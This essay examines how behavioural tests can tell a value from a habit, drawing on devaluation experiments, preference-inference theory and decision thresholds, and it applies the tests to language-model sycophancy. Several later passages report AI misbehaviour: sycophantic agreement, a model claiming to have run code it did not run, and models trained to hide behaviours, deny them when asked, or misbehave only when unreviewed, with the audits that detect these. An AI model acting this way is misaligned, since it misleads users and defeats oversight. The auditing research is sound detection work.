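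The students who adjusted less also rated gold as less unpleasant after the announcement. Across all the students, the correlation between how well the devaluation had worked and how much their pressing changed was 0.32. The researchers also reanalysed the two earlier datasets and found correlations of about 0.20 and 0.28. They conclude that much of what looked like habit was goal-directed behaviour by people for whom the devaluation had failed.

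That is plausible, but the correlations are modest and leave most of the variation unexplained. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and they had predicted a single group of goal-directed students but found two. None of the students had their reward devalued by eating, so the change from food to money could explain some of the difference from the earlier results.

Some students in their data never pressed for gold after the announcement, yet the analysis put them in the less sensitive group because they had pressed so rarely beforehand that stopping made little difference to their score. The same could happen in any cost test. If fares rise, a woman who gives up her one taxi a month shows a smaller drop than a man who goes from thirty to twenty, even though she has stopped completely.

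People may still form habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a mobile phone game that did make people less sensitive to devaluation after longer training, although the more engaged players tended to stay goal-directed. Other experiments have found that habitual errors appear when people must answer quickly and disappear when they have time to prepare. An announced price gives people a reason to stop and think, so a slow, careful cost test may hide the habit it is meant to detect. Different tests may also measure different things. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, compared six tasks and found no sign that their measures of habit overlapped or that any matched the habits people reported in daily life.

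A tester should therefore check, for each person separately, that they have noticed the loss and mind it. The tester could ask the woman on the bus what the fare is, and offer her two equally good buses at different fares. If she doesn't pick the cheaper one, the tester can't tell why she takes the express from the fact that she keeps taking it when its fare rises.

### A planner that looks like a creature of habit

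An agent may know about a loss and mind it, yet fail to take it into account when choosing. In *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023) simulated an animal with no habits. Each time it comes to a lever, it works out what pressing will lead to and whether that is worth having. It also sorts its experience into situations, each with its own rules, and has to infer which situation it is in.

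Garrett and colleagues first gave the simulated animal 30 trials in which pressing the lever produced a good pellet, then 15 trials in which eating a pellet brought illness. The animal mostly treated the illness as new information about the situation it already knew, so it stopped expecting pellets to be good and pressed less. When the initial training lasted 60 trials instead, the illness was more surprising, and the animal more often inferred that it was in a new situation with different rules. Back at the lever, it recognised the old situation, where pellets were still good, and kept pressing. When it was offered a pellet without the lever, it refused, because that resembled the situation in which it had been ill.

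Psychologists usually take this pattern as the signature of a habit, yet every press came from a plan.

People can reason in the same way. A man has eaten the fish soup in his office canteen every Friday for ten years. On holiday, the fish soup at his hotel makes him violently ill, and he can't face it for the rest of the week. Back at work on Friday, he orders it in the canteen as usual. He may have reasoned that the hotel was the problem, though his colleagues may think he is just following habit.

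The simulation shows only that rats or people could work like this, not that they do. Garrett and colleagues think brains probably use simpler, habit-like methods as well. Their model reproduces an experiment from Bouton's laboratory, in which rats that learned to dislike the pellets in one place kept pressing a lever for them in another. It explains less well why animals keep pressing when experimenters reduce the food's appeal by feeding them beforehand, since an animal should be able to tell from being full that the situation has changed. It also doesn't easily explain why animals keep pressing after the lever has stopped producing food.

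This suggests that a cost test is safer when the subject encounters the cost at the moment of choice. A mink that must push a heavier door feels the weight as it chooses, so it can hardly treat the weight as a fact about somewhere else. The man in the canteen learned about his loss in a hotel, so he may think it applies only there. A tester who wants to know whether he is acting from habit should find out what he expects from the canteen's soup, or wait until it makes him ill.

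### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

All these repairs call for more observation, but there is a limit that no amount of observation removes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, were interested in AI systems that learn what people want by watching them. They divide an agent into two parts. The reward, R, says how much the agent wants each action in each situation. The planner, p, turns the reward into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce a policy, π, which is a complete list of what the agent does in every situation:

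p(R) = π

The tester sees the policy and tries to infer the reward, but many pairs of planner and reward produce the same policy. The simplest example is a perfect maximizer of R and a perfect minimizer of −R. Their rewards are opposite, but both always pick the option with the highest R, because that option has the lowest −R.

Suppose R gives a woman 4 points for arriving on time by express bus, minus 1 point for each pound of the fare, and 0 points for taking the slow bus.

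| Fare | R: express, slow | Maximizer of R takes | −R: express, slow | Minimizer of −R takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 2, 0 | Express | −2, 0 | Express |
| £3 | 1, 0 | Express | −1, 0 | Express |
| £5 | −1, 0 | Slow bus | 1, 0 | Slow bus |

The maximizer likes being on time and dislikes paying. The minimizer has the opposite preferences and always does what satisfies them least. Both give up the express at the same fare and behave the same way on holiday, so trying a fourth fare or following the traveller on holiday won't show which one she is. A new price or setting is one more situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the tester already knows what the agent does in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and the minimizer would give the same answer as the maximizer.

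Two other pairs of planner and reward bear even more directly on values and habits. In one, the reward is zero everywhere and the planner produces the agent's policy regardless, so the agent has habits but no values. In the other, the reward is 1 for whatever the agent actually does in each situation and 0 for everything else, and the planner takes the largest immediate reward, so the agent values everything it does. Both pairs fit any complete record of an agent's behaviour.

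Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't exclude these ones, though most people would reject them as absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Turning a maximizer of R into a minimizer of −R takes little more than two minus signs, so the second program is hardly longer than the first. The programs for the agent that is all habit and the agent that values everything need little beyond the policy itself, so they are among the shortest. A sensible account of a person has to include what she wants and also where, and how badly, she fails to get it. That probably makes it longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this without proving it. As with "grue", the length of a description depends on the language, so the results hold only for reasonable programming languages.

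The limit matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the person, but less to someone who only wants to predict what she will do. A tennis club that needs a punctual treasurer can rely equally on the maximizer or the minimizer. But a cheaper express would please the maximizer and, if −R describes what the minimizer really wants, hurt the minimizer slightly.

Assumptions about the agent can remove the ambiguity. If the tester assumes that the woman always chooses what she wants most, then watching her in enough different situations reveals her reward, apart from harmless changes such as doubling all the points. But people don't always choose what they want most. A tester who allows only for random slips will mistake a repeated error for a preference, and conclude that an employee who has never looked at his insurance strongly prefers it. The economists' model of taste and repetition is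 more useful because it allows for one systematic departure from taste, specifies its form, and treats every extra pound as a loss.

The assumption that the woman would rather keep her money, other things being equal, excludes the minimizer, who loves to pay. It doesn't exclude the agent made entirely of habits, because that agent could have a separate habit for every fare. To exclude that agent, the tester must also assume that someone whose behaviour keeps leading to the same outcome, through many changes of price and circumstance, wants that outcome. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that they can't be learned from observation alone. They think people must share some of them, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The agreement has limits, and they cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the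 same behaviour in systematically different ways.

Looking inside the agent can help. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob, holds a very strong hand, and matches his bet. She may want his money and think from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She would make the same bet in both cases. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code could see whether she matches the bet when her estimated chance of winning is above one half or below it. But this works only if the number labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance, and the parts of a brain don't come with labels.

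## Using the tests together

A tester who makes a few assumptions about what the punctual woman wants can use her behaviour to help distinguish a value from a habit. This takes several tests, because each rules out only some of the possible explanations.

### Six steps

1. Fix the description. Before seeing any new choices, the tester writes down "she arrives on time when somebody is waiting for her", and beside it a rival, "she hurries whenever she sees a time written next to a plan". This stops the tester from adjusting the description to fit the results. It doesn't show that either description is right, and both may predict the same journeys.
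2. Change the setting. The tester asks her to leave her watch at home and meet a friend at a café when the market closes. If she is still on time, neither the watch nor a written time explains it, but a cue that the tester missed might, and so might a bias that appears everywhere. If she is late, she may still value punctuality in some roles, such as at work.
3. Make the outcome worthless. Her sister rings to say that dinner will be an hour late. If the woman sits down again with her book, the clock alone isn't driving her out of the house. She could still have any number of reasons for wanting to be on time, including the best seat at the table. If she leaves anyway, she may be acting from habit, or she may not believe her sister.
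4. Impose a temporary cost. The fare on her express bus rises to £5 for a month. If she cuts down, and goes back as soon as she hears that the fare has fallen, a habit of repeating her last choice is a poor explanation. A habit built up over years of journeys might still explain it. If she doesn't cut down, she may not have noticed the fare, or she may have a value that she won't trade for money.
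5. Block the usual means. The bus company cancels the express. If she catches the slow bus twenty minutes earlier, she wasn't just attached to the express. But a smoker who runs out of cigarettes also looks for substitutes, so this step can't tell a value from a craving.
6. Look for protection from outside the setting. On a day when she has nowhere to be, she turns down a cheaper flat because the trains there are unreliable. A goal that she adopts for each journey and then drops wouldn't explain this. Dread of being late would, so the tester should also ask whether she would accept a free treatment that stopped her minding about lateness.

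The order of the tests matters because one test can change what the next one measures. A month of high fares may break the woman's routine, so the tester should ask her sister to ring before the fare goes up.

### Four cases

The table applies these steps to four preferences. The first row describes each one, and each remaining cell contains either data or a prediction. The predictions assume that the judge's impartiality is a value, that the goblins are a habit, and that the migrant's taste is close to a value. For sycophancy, they compare a model that merely echoes users' opinions with one that aims to please.

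| Step | Judge's impartiality | Goblin metaphors | Migrant's food tastes | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the description | Gives both sides an equal hearing when acting as a judge | Compares things to small, troublesome creatures | Eats the grain of his home state | Agrees with a user at the expense of accuracy |
| Change the setting | Data: real judges split along cultural lines on political issues, but not when interpreting statutes | Data: spread to answers given without the personality that OpenAI rewarded, and to a later model that never offered it | Data: persists after a move to another state | Data: 93% with a casual prompt, 2% with an expert one |
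| Make the outcome worthless | Prediction: stops timing her interruptions once the parties have settled | Prediction: continues for a reader who finds whimsy tiresome | Prediction: refuses spoiled rice | Prediction: if the user dislikes agreement, the echo continues and the pleaser stops |
| Impose a temporary cost | Prediction: refuses every bribe, but would bend a minor ruling to save her son | Prediction: under a tight word limit, keeps the creatures and cuts useful detail | Data: keeps the food at a loss of calories, though the loss is lasting | Prediction: if agreeing would ruin the user's project, the echo continues and the pleaser gives way |
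| Block the usual means | Prediction: hands over a case that she can't hear fairly | Prediction: without the word "goblin", picks another creature | Prediction: asks relatives to send rice | Prediction: if told not to agree, the echo stops and the pleaser turns to flattery |
| Look for protection from outside | Prediction: gives time or money to other courts after retiring | Prediction: leaves creatures out of a style guide for another model | Prediction: teaches his children to cook it | Data, indirect: language models that judge answers prefer the more agreeable one 75–85% of the time |

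Only six of the twenty test results are data, and four of those six come from changing the setting. That step is the one most likely to misclassify role-bound values and pervasive habits.

The only data for the judge example comes from Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *“Ideology” or “Situation Sense”?*. They gave 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public problems in statutory interpretation that were likely to trigger political bias. The public's answers followed their cultural values, but the judges' answers did not, even though the same judges were divided along cultural lines over climate change and marijuana legalisation.

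This is good evidence that real judges' neutrality can be limited to their role, but it concerns politics, not family, and it doesn't show that judges value neutrality. Kahan and colleagues think legal training and experience teach people to notice what matters legally in a case, and law students were only modestly less biased than the public. A judge could acquire that skill without caring about fairness, which was MacIntyre's worry about people who are good at their current role.

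The first sycophancy result is just as hard to interpret. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) reports 93% sycophantic agreement under a casual framing, 5% under a neutral one and 2% under an expert one. The casual prompt may have cued agreement, or it may have suggested that the user wanted company more than correction. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) reports that three models gave in to a wrong opinion more often when the user pressed it over several rounds than when the user stated it once, even on questions they could otherwise answer correctly.

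The description is also less settled for sycophancy than for goblins. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main ways researchers measure it, and complained that none of this research checks how people perceive the answers. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a definition that a tester could adopt in advance. The user must give a cue that invites agreement, the model must move towards it, and the answer must lose independent judgement or a needed correction as a result, so a warm but honest answer doesn't count.

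### When tests agree

If all the tests point to a value, the strength of the evidence depends on how much the tests differ. Campbell and Fiske's *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959) argued that every score reflects the method of measurement as well as the trait, so psychologists should measure each trait by at least two methods and use each method on at least two traits. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a measurement is reliable, but only agreement between very different methods shows that it is valid, meaning that it measures the intended trait.

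One of their examples closely resembles the persistence test. In interviews with 57 people, attitudes towards fathers and attitudes towards bosses correlated at 0.64. A psychologist with only the interviews could easily have concluded that attitudes to authority persist from home to work. But the same people also described their fathers and bosses on a checklist of traits, and the interview and checklist measures of their attitudes towards their bosses correlated at −0.10, so much of the apparent persistence probably came from the interview method.

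They found the same problem in research on rats. Hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated at 0.87, about as closely as each measure agreed with itself when repeated. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box. A researcher who used only the wheel might have mistaken hunger and thirst for a single drive.

By this standard, watching the punctual woman at a second hotel mostly checks reliability. Making an outcome worthless and raising its cost seem more distinct as tests, but both fail if the agent doesn't know about the change. An employee who never opens his post will miss a letter saying his insurance no longer covers anything, and another saying its price has doubled. He keeps the insurance in both cases, which looks like habit, so the second test adds nothing to the first.

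Tests on language models can share other flaws. The model may recognise every prompt as a test, or the same kind of model may score all the answers. To reduce the second problem, *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) uses human ratings of the models' behaviour as its main standard, because judge models may share biases with the models they rate. It also doesn't let any judge model rate a model from its own provider.

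*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that differs more fundamentally from prompting. The test is to train a model on blatant examples of a behaviour while letting only a small random share of its parameters change, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour in hidden form should pick it up more readily. The researchers tried this on five pairs of models. In each pair, one model misbehaved only when its instructions implied that nobody would review its answers. Ten prompting methods couldn't distinguish the two models in a pair, but the limited training distinguished them in all five pairs.

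Kane and colleagues also tested Qwen3.6, which sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. With only 5% of its parameters free to change, the model reached 64% of the score it got from unrestricted training on this behaviour, compared with 0% for lashing out in anger or recommending hard drugs. If prompting and limited training both show a behaviour, they are unlikely to both be wrong in the same way. But a tic would presumably also be easy to relearn, so limited training is better evidence that a behaviour is there than that it expresses a value. They also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

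Two tests sometimes give conflicting results. Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible reasons: neither method measures the trait adequately, one of them measures something else, or the trait isn't a single thing. Sycophancy may be an example of the third. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) proposes that it comes in three forms, based on warmth, approval-seeking and conflict avoidance. This is still a hypothesis, but if it is right, a warm model and an approval-seeking one should respond differently to the same trade-off.

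Campbell and Fiske also warn against tests that agree too closely with tests meant to measure something else. If a procedure classifies both a judge's impartiality and nail-biting as values, its result provides very little evidence that the judge's impartiality is a value. A tester should therefore run the same steps on a preference that is almost certainly a habit.

### Measuring the error rates

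The strength of any result as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how often values produce that result with how often habits do. A tester can measure those rates only on agents whose dispositions are already known. Nobody has that knowledge about the judge or the migrant, but researchers can train a known disposition into a language model, as Højmark and colleagues did to check their measure of reward-seeking.

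*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests a related task, identifying a model's hidden behaviour. It uses 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each further trained not to confess it. An AI investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time using ordinary chat alone. With its best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target model to continue, it succeeded between 82.6% and 86.6% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from demonstrations, and the gain largely disappeared when those models had also had the stronger training against confession.

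An error rate measured on one kind of model can therefore be badly wrong for another. AuditBench also labels what each model does, but not why. To calibrate a test for values, researchers would need pairs of models that normally behave alike, where one responds to what its behaviour achieves and the other responds only to a cue. They would first have to decide what counts as a value. They could then use the pairs to check whether a test detects values as they defined them, but not whether their definition is right.

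Models trained for such tests may also be odd in other ways. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment, reports that most of the purpose-trained models had much less coherent preferences than the models they were made from. That is a serious flaw in a model meant to stand in for an agent with stable values. Some AuditBench models also brought up their training material unprompted. In one group, 15.2% of 18,584 answers mentioned the fictional AI system in the models' training documents or its fictional maker.

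One of AuditBench's developers replied that the set's Qwen models were trained without reasoning, which probably explained their broken reasoning, and that the main results came from Llama models. Another commenter thought the loss of coherence might be real but found the rest of the evidence weak. Neither reply shows that the purpose-trained models resemble ordinary ones. *On Model Organisms* notes that biologists' model organisms come from the wild and share ancestors with the organisms they represent, unlike animals from which researchers have removed a gene. A model trained to hide a loyalty is more like an animal with a gene removed.

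Traits that arose by accident can supplement the purpose-trained models. For example, nobody at OpenAI intended to encourage GPT-5.4's goblin metaphors, so if a test classified them as a value, that would count against the test. One such case can expose a bad test, but estimating an error rate would take many.

### Which mistake is worse

Even a tester who knows the error rates has to decide how sure to be before acting. Let p be the probability that a preference is a value, V the harm of treating a value as a habit, and H the harm of treating a habit as a value. Treating the preference as a habit has an expected harm of pV, while treating it as a value has an expected harm of (1 − p)H. The second is smaller when

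p > H / (H + V)

Suppose a designer wants to remove a language model's tics. She thinks that leaving a tic in, where it will irritate millions of people, is four times as bad as removing a harmless preference that she could restore later. This sets her threshold at 80%, so she removes a trait unless she is at least that sure it is a value.

Now suppose the manager of a care home is thinking of replacing a resident's rice with cheaper bread. The resident moved from Kerala forty years ago and has asked for rice every day since he arrived. If rice is only a habit, continuing to serve it costs her a little money. If it is part of how he stays close to his family, she judges that taking it away would be nineteen times as bad as spending that money unnecessarily. Her threshold is 1/20, so she should keep serving rice unless she is at least 95% sure that it is only a habit.

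If each preference has a 43% chance of being a value, the designer should remove the trait and the manager should leave the rice alone. A new test result would change the designer's decision only if values produce that result more than five times as often as habits do. It would change the manager's decision only if habits produce it about fourteen times as often as values do.

The thresholds depend on the decision, not on who makes it. If the trait might be a concern for honesty, the designer may think that removing it by mistake would be nine times as bad as leaving a tic in. Her threshold then falls to 10%, so she should keep the trait if the probability that it is a value is 43%.

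The manager can ask the resident why he wants rice, though he may never have thought about it. She could also tell him one day that the rice is stale, and another day that choosing it means missing an outing, and see whether he still asks for it. If each result favoured habit by four to one and the two were independent, together they would favour it by sixteen to one, enough to justify the change. But if he is hard of hearing and missed what she said both times, she has learned nothing about why he asks for rice.
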